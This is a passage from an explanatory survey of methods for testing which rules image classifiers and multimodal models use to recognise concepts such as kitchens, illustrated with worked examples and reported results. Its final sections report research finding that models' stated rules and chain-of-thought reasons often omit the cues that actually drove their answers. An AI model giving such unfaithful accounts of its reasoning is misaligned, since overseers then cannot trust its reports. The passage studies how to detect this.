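| Workplace (sum) | 0 | 0.2 |
| – laboratory | 0 | 0.2 |
| – office | 0 | 0 |
| Outdoor place (sum) | 0 | 0.2 |
| – beach | 0 | 0.2 |
| – street | 0 | 0 |

For each photograph, the classifier assigns a probability of 60% to "kitchen" and 20% to each of two other labels. The three labels for photograph A all fall within one category of the human hierarchy, but those for photograph B fall in three distant branches. Boggust and colleagues would call the uncertainty about A aligned with the hierarchy and the uncertainty about B misaligned.

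### Three measures

*Abstraction match* measures how much uncertainty disappears one level up. It uses entropy, which is 0 when one concept has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads:

H = −(sum of v × log v over the concepts at one level)

abstraction match = H(lower level) − H(higher level), averaged over the images.

With base-2 logarithms, both photographs have a class-level entropy of 1.37. Photograph A's entropy falls to 0 at the group level, so its match is 1.37. Photograph B's entropy stays at 1.37, so its match is 0.

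Merging classes can never raise the entropy, so even a meaningless hierarchy gets some credit. Two random classes out of 100 share a group 4% of the time if there are 20 groups of five, and 49% of the time if there are two groups of 50. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation with the classes shuffled between groups. The measure also doesn't use the true label, so a kitchen photograph that the classifier splits between "beach" and "street" gets a perfect match.

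*Concept co-confusion* measures how often the model divides its probability between two particular concepts:

co-confusion = sum of H(v₁, v₂) over the images / sum of H(0.5, 0.5) over the images.

Values of 0.4 and 0.6 count for more than 0.1 and 0.9 because they are closer to an even split between the two concepts. The formula works as intended when the two values add up to 1, but otherwise it can give misleading results. In photograph B, the values for "kitchen" and "bathroom" are 0.6 and 0, and the formula gives 0.44 even though the model assigned no probability to "bathroom". Rescaling each pair to add up to 1 would give 0 for photograph B and 0.81 for photograph A.

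*Subgraph preference* is the share of images for which the largest value in one part of the graph exceeds the largest value in another. In both photographs, the largest value among the home rooms (0.6) exceeds the largest among the workplaces, so the preference for home rooms is 100%. A part with more concepts has more chances to contain the largest value. To compare specific concepts with general ones, a researcher has to use the probabilities from before the summing, because a general concept's sum is never smaller than the values below it.

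### Mistakes that did not follow the hierarchy

Boggust and colleagues applied this to a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. CIFAR-100's own hierarchy sorts the classes into 20 broader groups of five. The network labelled 67.7% of the test images correctly.

For nearly half of the images, the network was confident in one class or one broader group, and these images accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter of all images, and half of the mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four unrelated concepts. Boggust and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes were not harmless confusions between similar things, such as two species of tree.

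The conclusion is probably right, and the 18% may even be too generous to the network. As described, the category requires confidence in a single class or group but not in the correct one, so an elephant confidently labelled "mushroom" would count. It is less clear how much the hierarchy adds. The figures imply that the network was wrong on roughly 12% of the images in the confident category and about half of the rest. But confident predictions are usually more accurate, so the class probabilities alone might separate these two sets of images almost as well.

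The results for single groups are more informative. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty. Grouping also removed much of the uncertainty for trees, but little for "medium mammals", "non-insect invertebrates" and "vehicles 2". "Vehicles 2" exists only because CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes per group, which splits its vehicles arbitrarily into two groups.

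A mismatch can therefore come from the hierarchy rather than the network. For one image, the network split its prediction between shark, whale and dolphin, which most people would accept as similar. Under the hierarchy, this counts as confusion between distant concepts, since sharks are fish and the other two are mammals. Boggust and colleagues suggest that a developer who only cares about appearance could write a hierarchy based on that instead. This is reasonable, but rewriting the hierarchy after seeing the results creates the same problem as Ziengs's revised requirements, so the developer should test the new version on a different network or new images.

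They also tried the method on text, using five language models. For most of the models and tasks, it showed a stronger preference for specific answers over general ones than an existing benchmark had suggested. In a medical case, four experts compared the diagnosis codes in a set of hospital records with the World Health Organization's hierarchy and found excessive use of codes for "unspecified" conditions.

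### What confusion can reveal

The method assumes that a model confuses concepts it has learned to treat as similar. This is plausible on average, but some confusion has other causes, such as a photograph that shows two objects or is too blurred for anyone to recognise.

Confident models are a bigger problem. Suppose a classifier gives a kitchen photograph scores of 10 for "kitchen", 4 for "bathroom" and 2 for "office". The kitchen probability is 99.7%, and moving up to "home room" removes only about 0.03 of entropy. Some methods for correcting overconfidence divide all the scores by the same number. Dividing by 4 here raises the abstraction match to 0.62 without changing the labels, their order or the network's internal numbers. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited when a model is confidently correct, and suggest extracting relations from the model's internal numbers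 instead.

The outputs are also a crude proxy for those numbers. A network may confuse kitchens with bathrooms because both have sinks or because both have tiles, and the probabilities would look the same either way. A scene classifier has no output for "oven" or "sink", so this method cannot test any relation between the two.

### Human categories inside the network

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) directly compared networks' internal representations with human judgments. People saw three images and chose the odd one out. A network's choice is the image that remains after pairing the two with the most similar representations. The researchers built a set of these triplets, called Levels, that covers three degrees of difference: broadly different categories, fine distinctions within one category, and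 the boundary between classes.

For broad categories, the networks agreed with people on between 36% and 57% of triplets, where chance is 33%. ViT-B, a standard image classifier, had the lowest agreement. People agreed with one another about 62% of the time. At class boundaries, ordinary classifiers and networks trained to match images with captions scored between 82% and 94%, while a network trained to write captions scored 70%.

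Classifier training rewards a network for separating lizards from lemons, but not for placing lizards closer to fish than to lemons. ViT-B placed images of lizards close to images of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A classifier can therefore be accurate on every class and still lack the broader human categories.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks' uncertainty with people's. They measured a network's uncertainty by how evenly matched the three similarities in a triplet were, and people's by how long they took to answer. For broad categories, the two were almost unrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.18). Boggust and colleagues use a different kind of uncertainty, calculated from class probabilities, but this result is still a reason to doubt that a network's uncertainty follows human categories.

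The researchers then trained another network to imitate human odd-one-out choices, used it to label many new triplets, and adjusted the original networks to agree with those labels. Agreement on broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%. This is higher than the agreement between people because the networks' answers are compared with the majority's. The adjusted networks also did better in 32 of 40 tests of learning new classes from one example each. The human categories seem to be useful for generalising, although this does not show which of them a classifier uses for a given label.

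### Objects that go together

Triplets can test thematic relations too. One triplet might contain an oven, a sink, and a safe with the same shape and colour as the oven. If a network has learned that ovens and sinks go together, its representation of the oven should be closer to that of the sink than to that of the safe. Networks often fail such tests when the unrelated object has a matching shape, and their accuracy at naming objects does not reliably predict how well they do. Networks trained on captioned images tend to do better, possibly because captions mention related objects together.

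If an oven and a sink both appear in front of kitchen cabinets, the network may represent the two pictures as similar because of the cabinets. Cut-out objects on a plain background avoid this problem, but they look less like the photographs the network was trained on.

Another approach is to extract the relations from the network without choosing pairs in advance. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, do this for CLIP. They divide each image into patches and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each patch using about 12 active concepts out of 8,192. A program names the concepts by comparing them with CLIP's numbers for words. It then looks for concepts that are active in the same patches:

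link from child to parent = child's strength in patches where both are active / child's strength in all patches.

Suppose "turtle shell" is active in four patches with strengths of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and "turtle" is active in the first three of them. The link from "turtle shell" to "turtle" is (3 + 2 + 2)/8, or about 0.88. If this exceeds a chosen threshold, "turtle" becomes a parent of "turtle shell". The reverse link is probably weaker, because "turtle" is also active on heads and flippers.

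This is a weighted form of the confidence that SECA calculates for its rules, and both can be high simply because the parent concept is common. A concept active in 90% of all patches would have a link of roughly 0.9 from almost any other concept, related or not. Dividing the link by the parent's frequency, as lift does, would help identify such cases.

In a study with five annotators per item, people rated most of the parent–child pairs as mostly or fully related. Among pairs whose concepts were consistent and related, an AI model's judgments of direction matched about 80% of the links. Both results suggest that the pairs make sense to people. They don't show whether "turtle shell" affects CLIP's response to "turtle", since the links are based only on counts of which concepts are active together.

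The method also leaves out the relation between an oven and a sink, because the two objects rarely share a patch and their link would be close to 0. Similarly, "oven AND sink" covers no positions in the formulas of Mu and Andreas. Wittenmayer and colleagues want to exclude such links, because they regard one between "cow" and "field" as spurious. The parent concepts in their method are broader categories or whole objects. Someone studying which things go together, however, would want to find pairs like the cow and the field.

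Counting co-occurrence over whole images instead would mostly reflect which objects appear together in the photographs. Even separate, perfect detectors for ovens and sinks would both be active in every picture that has both objects. A better sign of a learned association is a sink detector that, among pictures with no visible sink, responds more strongly to rooms with an oven. Cabinets or tiles could also cause this response, so the tester would then have to remove the oven from the same pictures and see whether the response falls.

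### An association the classifier may not use

Even a clear association would not show that the classifier uses the oven and the sink to recognise a kitchen, just as representing a concept doesn't mean using it. Two invented networks, each with two internal numbers, illustrate the gap:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal numbers for an oven | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Internal numbers for a sink | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
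| Cosine similarity of oven and sink | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen score | 4 × second number | 4 × first number × second number |

Network 1 has the strongest possible association between ovens and sinks. But its second number responds only to wall cabinets, so removing the oven and the sink would not change the kitchen score. Network 2 has no association between the two objects and applies a strict AND.

An association can even undermine the rule. Suppose a network answers "kitchen" when its oven detector and its sink detector both exceed 0.5. If the sink detector gives 0.6 whenever there is an oven, because the two so often appeared together in training, the network will answer "kitchen" for a room with an oven but no sink. Its labels then depend only on the oven, even though its last step is an AND. This could realistically happen, since Shetty and colleagues found that sink scores often depend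 on neighbouring objects.

### Checking against formal knowledge bases

*Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general check, which compares a model's concepts and relations with an *ontology*, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. WordNet is one example, and ConceptNet and Cyc cover more everyday knowledge. If an ontology states that a head is part of a person, a network that detects a head should also detect a person, and a program could count the exceptions.

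A researcher can take a known relation, such as "is part of", and look for a pattern in the network that represents it. Another method is to take a relation that is easy to calculate, such as cosine similarity, and check whether it behaves as an ontology of human concepts predicts. This second method could expose unwanted associations, such as one between "apron" and "female".

The cosine similarity between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which concept is a kind of the other. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend representing concepts as regions instead of single directions. The region for "dog" could then lie inside the region for "animal", and the regions for two concepts could overlap.

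They also reproduce an example of how far a network's groupings can differ from an ontology's. WordNet puts the dugong, a sea mammal, with the elephant and the gazelle. A small ResNet grouped it with the snorkel, the jellyfish and the coral, apparently because they share an underwater background. This grouping fails a test of "is a kind of" but does fairly well on a test of "goes together with", so a tester has to decide which relation the network's similarities should reflect.

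Massidda and Bacciu already did some of this in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, apparently an earlier work. They matched neurons in scene classifiers to WordNet concepts. Nobody had labelled "animal", so they combined the outlines of cats, dogs and other creatures. Combining outlines this way raised the number of available concepts from 672 to 1,177. They then grouped neurons whose concepts are close in WordNet. In one network, switching off 27 neurons for clothing cut the accuracy for "clothing store" by about 8 percentage points but barely affected most other scenes.

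This is reasonable evidence that the network uses those neurons to recognise clothing stores. But the grouping came from WordNet, so the result doesn't show that the network itself relates shirts to sweaters. Massidda and Bacciu came closer to testing a relation by measuring whether a pattern for one concept strengthens the pattern for a related concept in a later layer. It usually did, while randomly chosen concepts had no effect on average. But related concepts often cover the same pixels (every placental mammal is also an animal, for example), and random pairs don't control for that overlap.

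Since the 2024 proposal, Boggust and colleagues have compared models with formal hierarchies, but they used only the models' outputs. Wittenmayer and colleagues have extracted relations from a network's internal numbers, but they avoid a predefined hierarchy because it may not match what the network has learned. A tester could combine the two approaches by checking how many of the extracted pairs appear in WordNet. A pair missing from WordNet would not necessarily be an error, because WordNet is incomplete. Boggust and colleagues note that it omits many towns, for example.

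For the kitchen, an ontology would also need more than pairs of concepts. It might state that ovens are found in kitchens, and that sinks are found in kitchens and bathrooms, but a network could match both statements without combining the two objects. To check for the rule "oven AND sink", someone would first have to establish that people follow it, then add it to the ontology.

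## Classifiers with built-in rules and models that state their rules

The tests so far try to infer which rule a finished classifier follows. Two kinds of model seem to make this easier. Some classifiers contain a layer of named concepts and a readable rule that leads from those concepts to the label. Multimodal models, which accept images and text and answer in text, can produce a written rule when prompted. In both cases, the tester gets a rule like "oven AND sink, therefore kitchen" and then has to check whether the model follows it.

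### A layer of named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* classifies a photograph in two steps. A network turns the photograph into scores between 0 and 1, one for each concept on a fixed list, such as "oven", "sink" and "cabinets". A simpler second part computes the label from those scores alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. Training needs photographs with both class and concept labels, and it minimises

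loss = error on the class + α × error on the concepts,

where the developer chooses α.

The second part is usually a weighted sum, so anyone can see how many points an oven adds to the kitchen score. A tester can also enter values such as "oven 1, sink 0" directly and read off the label, so testing all four combinations of oven and sink requires no photo editing. But a weighted sum adds each object's points separately, so the interaction between the oven and the sink in the kitchen score is always zero.

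Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, therefore put logic gates between the concepts and the label. Each gate takes two concepts and can learn any of the 16 rules that are possible for two yes-or-no concepts. Concept scores are fractions, so the gates use arithmetic versions of the rules. Here are four of them, with a score of 0.9 for "oven" (o) and 0.8 for "sink" (s):

| Rule | Formula | Result |
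|---|---|---|
| oven AND sink | o × s | 0.72 |
| oven OR sink | o + s − o × s | 0.98 |
| exactly one of them | o + s − 2 × o × s | 0.26 |
| IF oven THEN sink | 1 − o + o × s | 0.82 |

A gate calculates all 16 results, multiplies each by a learned weight, and passes on the largest product. The 16 weights add up to 1. A final weighted sum turns the outputs of all the gates into class scores.

### What the gates learned

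The gates improved accuracy on three standard image collections. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for Vemuri and colleagues' model and three alternatives.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Animals (AwA2) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 75.2 | 88.8 | 55.4 |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 63.6 | 83.0 | 47.4 |
| Bottleneck with a small neural network as its second part | 72.6 | 89.2 | 65.0 |
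| LogicCBM | 81.1 | 90.0 | 68.5 |

On a collection of 539 kinds of scene, which is closer to the kitchen problem, LogicCBM and the standard bottleneck both scored about 85%. One rule LogicCBM learned was that a beach house has a railing or is a place for reading. Few people would give this rule for recognising a beach house, and a library also satisfies it. The rule can still be useful to the model as one of many terms in a sum, but then no single term is the model's whole rule for beach houses.

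The best evidence that the gates can learn a correct rule comes from artificial images. Vemuri and colleagues generated pictures of spheres, cones, cubes and cylinders, and defined each class by a formula, such as "a sphere or a cone but not both". The model recovered all three formulas they report, with no classification errors. In this test, however, the gates' outputs were the labels, whereas the photograph models sum over 60 to 600 gates before assigning a label.

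Missing rules are hard to interpret in models that classify photographs. Vemuri and colleagues found that pairing concepts at random worked as well as learning which ones to pair, so they used random pairs. The bird model has only 250 gates for the 48,516 possible pairs of its 312 concepts. If a kitchen model had the same proportions, "oven" and "sink" would have about a 0.5% chance of sharing a gate, so the absence of "oven AND sink" would not mean that the rule failed to fit the data.

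A gate's name can also be misleading. Suppose a gate gives a weight of 0.6 to "oven AND sink" and 0.4 to "oven". For a clear photograph of both objects, the AND rule contributes 0.6 and the oven rule 0.4, so a reader would call it an AND gate. For a photograph of an oven without a sink, the AND rule contributes 0, but the oven rule still contributes 0.4. Vemuri and colleagues summarize the logic of a class by recording which rule wins on photographs of that class. If nearly all the kitchen photographs included sinks, this summary would not show that the gate also responds to an oven alone.

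### Rules that a network selects for each photograph

Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, use rules to predict the concepts as well as the label. Their model, H-CMR, reads a few concepts directly from the image and derives the others. For each derived concept it stores several learned rules. Every rule is an AND of concepts, some of them with NOT. A neural network looks at the photograph and the concepts found so far, then gives each stored rule a probability:

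probability of the concept = sum over its rules of (probability of selecting the rule × result of the rule),

where the result is 1 if the rule's conditions hold and 0 if they don't. The model treats the label in the same way.

On four image collections, H-CMR predicted concepts about as accurately as the models Debot and colleagues compared it with. For birds, it learned "black throat if NOT yellow throat", which captures that the two exclude each other. For CIFAR-10, a collection of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, it learned "hooves if long neck". Both rules are false as general statements, since a throat can be white and a swan has a long neck but no hooves. However, a rule only has to give the right answer on the photographs for which the network selects it.

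A program can check these rules against a constraint directly, without a translation through CLIP. Debot and colleagues give the example that a bird with black wings must not also have white wings or be a pigeon. They describe the method but do not report an experiment with it. For kitchens, suppose the model stores two rules:

1. kitchen if oven AND sink
2. kitchen if oven AND cabinets

The program can prove that every predicted kitchen has an oven, because both rules require one. It can't prove that every room with an oven and a sink is a kitchen, because if the room has no cabinets and the network selects the second rule, the answer is "not kitchen". The network may never do this on a real photograph, but the rules allow it.

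A more serious consequence of the freedom to select rules is that H-CMR can report a rule that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. This follows from Debot and colleagues' proof that H-CMR can match any yes-or-no classifier. If the model has the rules "kitchen if sink" and "kitchen if NOT sink", exactly one of them is true of any photograph, so the network can produce either answer by selecting the right rule. Its answer could depend on the wall cabinets alone while the reported rule mentions only sinks. Debot and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage because it keeps accuracy high when the list of concepts is incomplete. They also add a training term that favours rules resembling the concepts in the photograph. For a kitchen with a sink, this would discourage "kitchen if NOT sink" but not exclude it.

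An experiment with H-CMR shows the trade-off. The task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. With a shorter list of concepts, H-CMR remained accurate and a standard bottleneck model did not. If a model stays accurate without the concepts that the answer depends on, the information must reach the label some other way.

### Extra information in a concept score

Even a standard bottleneck can pass on more than its concepts. Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as

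information in the concept score about the label > information in the true concept about the label.

Suppose a set of photographs has equal numbers of kitchens and bathrooms, all with a visible sink. The true concept "sink" is 1 in every photograph, so it carries no information about the room. If the model's sink score is 0.9 in every kitchen and 0.7 in every bathroom, then with a threshold of 0.5 the model is always right about the sink. But the score also identifies the room perfectly, so it leaks one bit of information. A second part that weights "sink" heavily could label all the rooms correctly, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it recognised kitchens by their sinks.

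*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped it predict "male". The paper points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect the model's performance. Its test starts with the concepts least related to the label and compares how well the label can be predicted from the model's scores and from the true annotations. In the earlier sink example, the sink scores would give 100% accuracy and the annotations 50%. The test repeats this comparison as it adds more concepts, then averages the gaps, counting only those where the model's scores predict the label better.

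The way developers train these models may encourage leakage. In AwA2 and CIFAR-100, every photograph of a class has the same concept labels, whether or not the concepts are visible. A kitchen model trained this way would learn to report a sink in every kitchen, even when the sink is out of view, so its "sink" score would partly mean "kitchen". Vemuri and colleagues got their best results with very little weight on the concepts. On birds, raising the concept weight α from 0.01 to 1 reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 41.9%. The model may have benefited from using its concept scores for something other than the concepts, but the larger concept term may also just have slowed the learning of the classes.

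A simple remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. The kitchens and bathrooms then get the same value for "sink", which removes the extra information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models of this kind. In the table above, yes-or-no concepts scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower than the standard bottleneck. Some of that loss may come from removing leakage, and some from removing real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.6 for a sink half hidden behind a tap. Rounding also can't stop a model from using wrong concept values to encode the class, although this would at least lower its concept accuracy.

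Concept embedding models make leakage worse because they represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, which leaves more room for other information. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), such a model had a leakage score of 0.098, compared with 0.052 for a standard bottleneck. A third design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so its predictions didn't depend on extra information in them. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the label only from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run per design. How to measure leakage is also unsettled. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the type of classifier used to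 estimate it.

Information can also leak between concepts. *Measuring What Matters* quantifies this leakage as how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do. This measure would detect the leakage in the sink score described earlier, which rises whenever there is an oven.

Some connection between the two scores is legitimate, because ovens and sinks do occur together. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, study whether concept-based models learn such relations. They compare the lists of numbers that a model learns for each concept. They also use relations to correct mistakes. For instance, if a model predicts two concepts that exclude each other, one prediction must be wrong. As with other measures of association, similar lists for "oven" and "sink" would not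 show that the kitchen label needs both.

### A sink unit that responds to tiles

Leakage adds information to a concept that may otherwise be correct, but a concept can also have the wrong meaning altogether. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied models in which a network detects concepts and fixed rules supplied by people turn those concepts into labels. Such models can predict labels very accurately even when their concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*, and rsbench, a benchmark for it, was released in 2024.

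Suppose a developer builds the rule "oven AND sink, therefore kitchen" into a classifier. In the training photographs, every room with a sink has wall tiles and no other room does, and the unit named "sink" learns to respond to the tiles.

| Photograph | "Oven" unit | "Sink" unit | Label | Correct by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In training:* tiled kitchen with oven and sink | 1 | 1 | kitchen | yes |
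| *In training:* tiled bathroom with sink | 0 | 1 | not kitchen | yes |
| *In training:* office | 0 | 0 | not kitchen | yes |
| *New:* kitchen with oven and sink, painted walls | 1 | 0 | not kitchen | no |
| *New:* tiled room with oven, no sink | 1 | 1 | kitchen | no |

The rule, the labels and the reported concepts are all correct on the training photographs. The rule is the one people asked for, and a program that checked it would find no error. The error is in what the unit detects, and only the last two photographs show it.

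Rules can leave even more freedom when the developer provides no concept labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a model that has to learn four digits from addition constraints alone. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 satisfies every constraint, and the paper traces such errors to symmetry in the constraints. AND is also symmetric, so a network trained only on "oven AND sink, therefore kitchen" could have an "oven" unit that detects sinks and a "sink" unit that detects ovens. Its labels would always be right, even on new photographs, but its explanation for a bathroom with a sink would wrongly list an oven.

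Concept labels would prevent that swap but not the confusion with tiles, because "tiles" and "sink" get identical labels on the training photographs. The developer needs photographs that show each without the other, and a few such photographs may not be enough. If the two labels differ in 1% of the photographs, a unit that responds only to tiles still has a concept accuracy of 99% for "sink", so the tester should report accuracy on that 1% separately.

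Another proposed remedy is *reconstruction*, which trains the model to redraw the image from its internal representation, so that the representation has to capture what is in the image. This may not help in the kitchen, because information about the tiles is at least as useful for redrawing the room as information about the sink. Marconato and Teso (2023) discuss the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, and Marconato and colleagues conclude that reasoning shortcuts are difficult to deal with. The tutorial *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) also covers concept-based models and includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk.

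A tester can at least check for this problem by removing the sink from photographs, as in the earlier removal tests, and recording the value of the "sink" unit as well as the label. If the unit stays at 1 until the tester also removes the tiles, its name is wrong.

### Asking a multimodal model for its rule

A tester can show a multimodal model a photograph and ask which features decided the label, without adding a special layer to the model. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four such models do this: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 VL 8B and LLaMA 4 Scout. In each task, a model received one or five labelled photographs from each of two to four classes and had to classify a new photograph. The photographs came from collections of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects.

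The models had to give either the label alone or the label with one of four kinds of explanation: a short text, a list of visible features, if-then rules, or axioms in description logic. Description logic is a formal language for defining categories, and its axioms can make a combination of features necessary for a class, sufficient for it, or both. For example, an axiom might define a room as a kitchen if and only if it has an oven and a sink. A program could then check whether that axiom is consistent with the others.

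Another model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine scales. The table shows accuracy in percent and the ratings for how specific each explanation is, how well its features distinguish the class from the alternatives, and how coherent it is.

| Requested with the label | Accuracy, Qwen3 VL 8B | Accuracy, average of the other three | Specific | Distinguishing | Coherent |
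|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 95.1 | 93.3 | – | – | – |
| text | 92.7 | 93.9 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 4.84 |
| features | 93.8 | 92.8 | 3.81 | 3.62 | 4.89 |
| if-then rules | 92.4 | 92.2 | 4.14 | 3.91 | 4.72 |
| formal axioms | 83.0 | 92.5 | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues emphasise that average accuracy fell steadily, from 93.8% to 90.1%, as the explanations became more formal. Most of this drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B. The average for the other three models fell by less than one point, and LLaMA 4 Scout did slightly better with axioms than without any explanation. The results suggest that one small model struggled with the format, and are weaker evidence that explaining makes classification harder in general.

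If-then rules got higher ratings than axioms, which is convenient for comparing a model's rule with "oven AND sink". But a high rating doesn't mean that the model used the rule, because the judge looked at the photograph and checked whether the named features were visible and relevant. If a model writes "IF oven AND sink THEN kitchen" for a room that has both, it will get a high rating even if it recognised the room by its cabinets.

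Explanations with more distinguishing features tended to accompany correct labels (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for the three informal types). This may be because some photographs are easy both to classify and to describe. The judge was told to ignore whether the label was right, but it could probably recognise many wrong labels and mark down the reasons given for them. Three researchers rated 192 of the explanations by hand, and their average ratings correlated with the judge's at above 0.60 on six of the nine scales. This supports using the judge as a substitute for human readers, though neither can see which features the model used.

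### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared rules stated by models with rules stated by people. They did not test photograph classifiers. Their 480 puzzles, from the ConceptARC collection, use small grids of coloured cells. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid.

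The researchers sorted each stated rule into three categories. A *correct-intended* rule uses the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, a *correct-unintended* rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead described finding the rarest values, sorting them and taking the second smallest. This rule also fits the examples and happened to give the right answer on the new grid.

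With the grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles, slightly more than people, who solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. The size of the difference between people and the models is uncertain because about 19% of people's correct answers came with no usable rule. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, while some of the models' unintended rules relied on the numbers used to encode the colours.

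When the models were given pictures too, the pattern reversed. o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. Newer models may score differently, but the distinction between giving the right answer and stating the right rule also applies to recognising kitchens. A model may answer "kitchen" because of the cabinets, or it may state that kitchens have ovens and sinks but fail to detect the sink.

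Sorting the rules into categories requires judgment. In a check with four annotators, pairs agreed on 84.8% of the rules, with an average kappa of 0.70. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test cases three times, the models' rules stayed in the same category across all three runs for only about 55% of the cases. A tester who asks a model twice why it called a room a kitchen may therefore get two different kinds of rule.

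### Checking what the model states

Beger and colleagues found that the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This check is a useful minimum, but different rules can give the same answer. "The middle colour" and "the second smallest of the rarest values" gave the same answer on the test grid, just as "oven AND sink" and "oven alone" do on ordinary kitchens and bathrooms. To tell such rules apart, the tester needs pictures on which they give different answers.

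Suppose a multimodal model states that a room is a kitchen if it has an oven and a sink. The tester prepares 100 scenes in the four versions from the removal tests and asks for labels. These results are invented:

| Objects left in the picture | Labelled "kitchen" | Expected from "oven AND sink" | Expected from "oven alone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| oven only | 90 | 0 | 100 |
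| sink only | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The stated rule predicts 293 of the 400 labels correctly (73%), while "oven alone" predicts 373 (93%), so the model's statement about sinks is a poor description of its behaviour.

The tester should collect the labels in separate sessions, without asking for reasons. Asking for an explanation can change the answers, as Qwen3 VL 8B's results show, so a rule obtained that way may not describe how the model labels photographs when it isn't asked to explain. It also helps to ask for the rule several times and to write down what the rule predicts before looking at the labels.

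Removal tests only cover objects that the tester thinks to remove. To test whether models report other influences, researchers add a cue that pushes the model toward a certain answer and check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with models that accept images. The models rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image compared with explicit cues in the text, even when they had been trained specifically for reasoning. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) extends the design by presenting an image cue and a text cue separately, together and in conflict. It counts the errors each cue causes separately from whether the model acknowledges the cue, because a model may mention a cue without following it, or the reverse.

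To test a model's stated rule for kitchens, a tester could add wall cabinets to pictures of offices. If the model starts to answer "kitchen" but its stated reasons never include the cabinets, those reasons omit something that changed the label. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models are least likely to mention subtle visual cues, such as objects in the background, so the cabinets' absence from a stated rule is weak evidence that the model ignores them.
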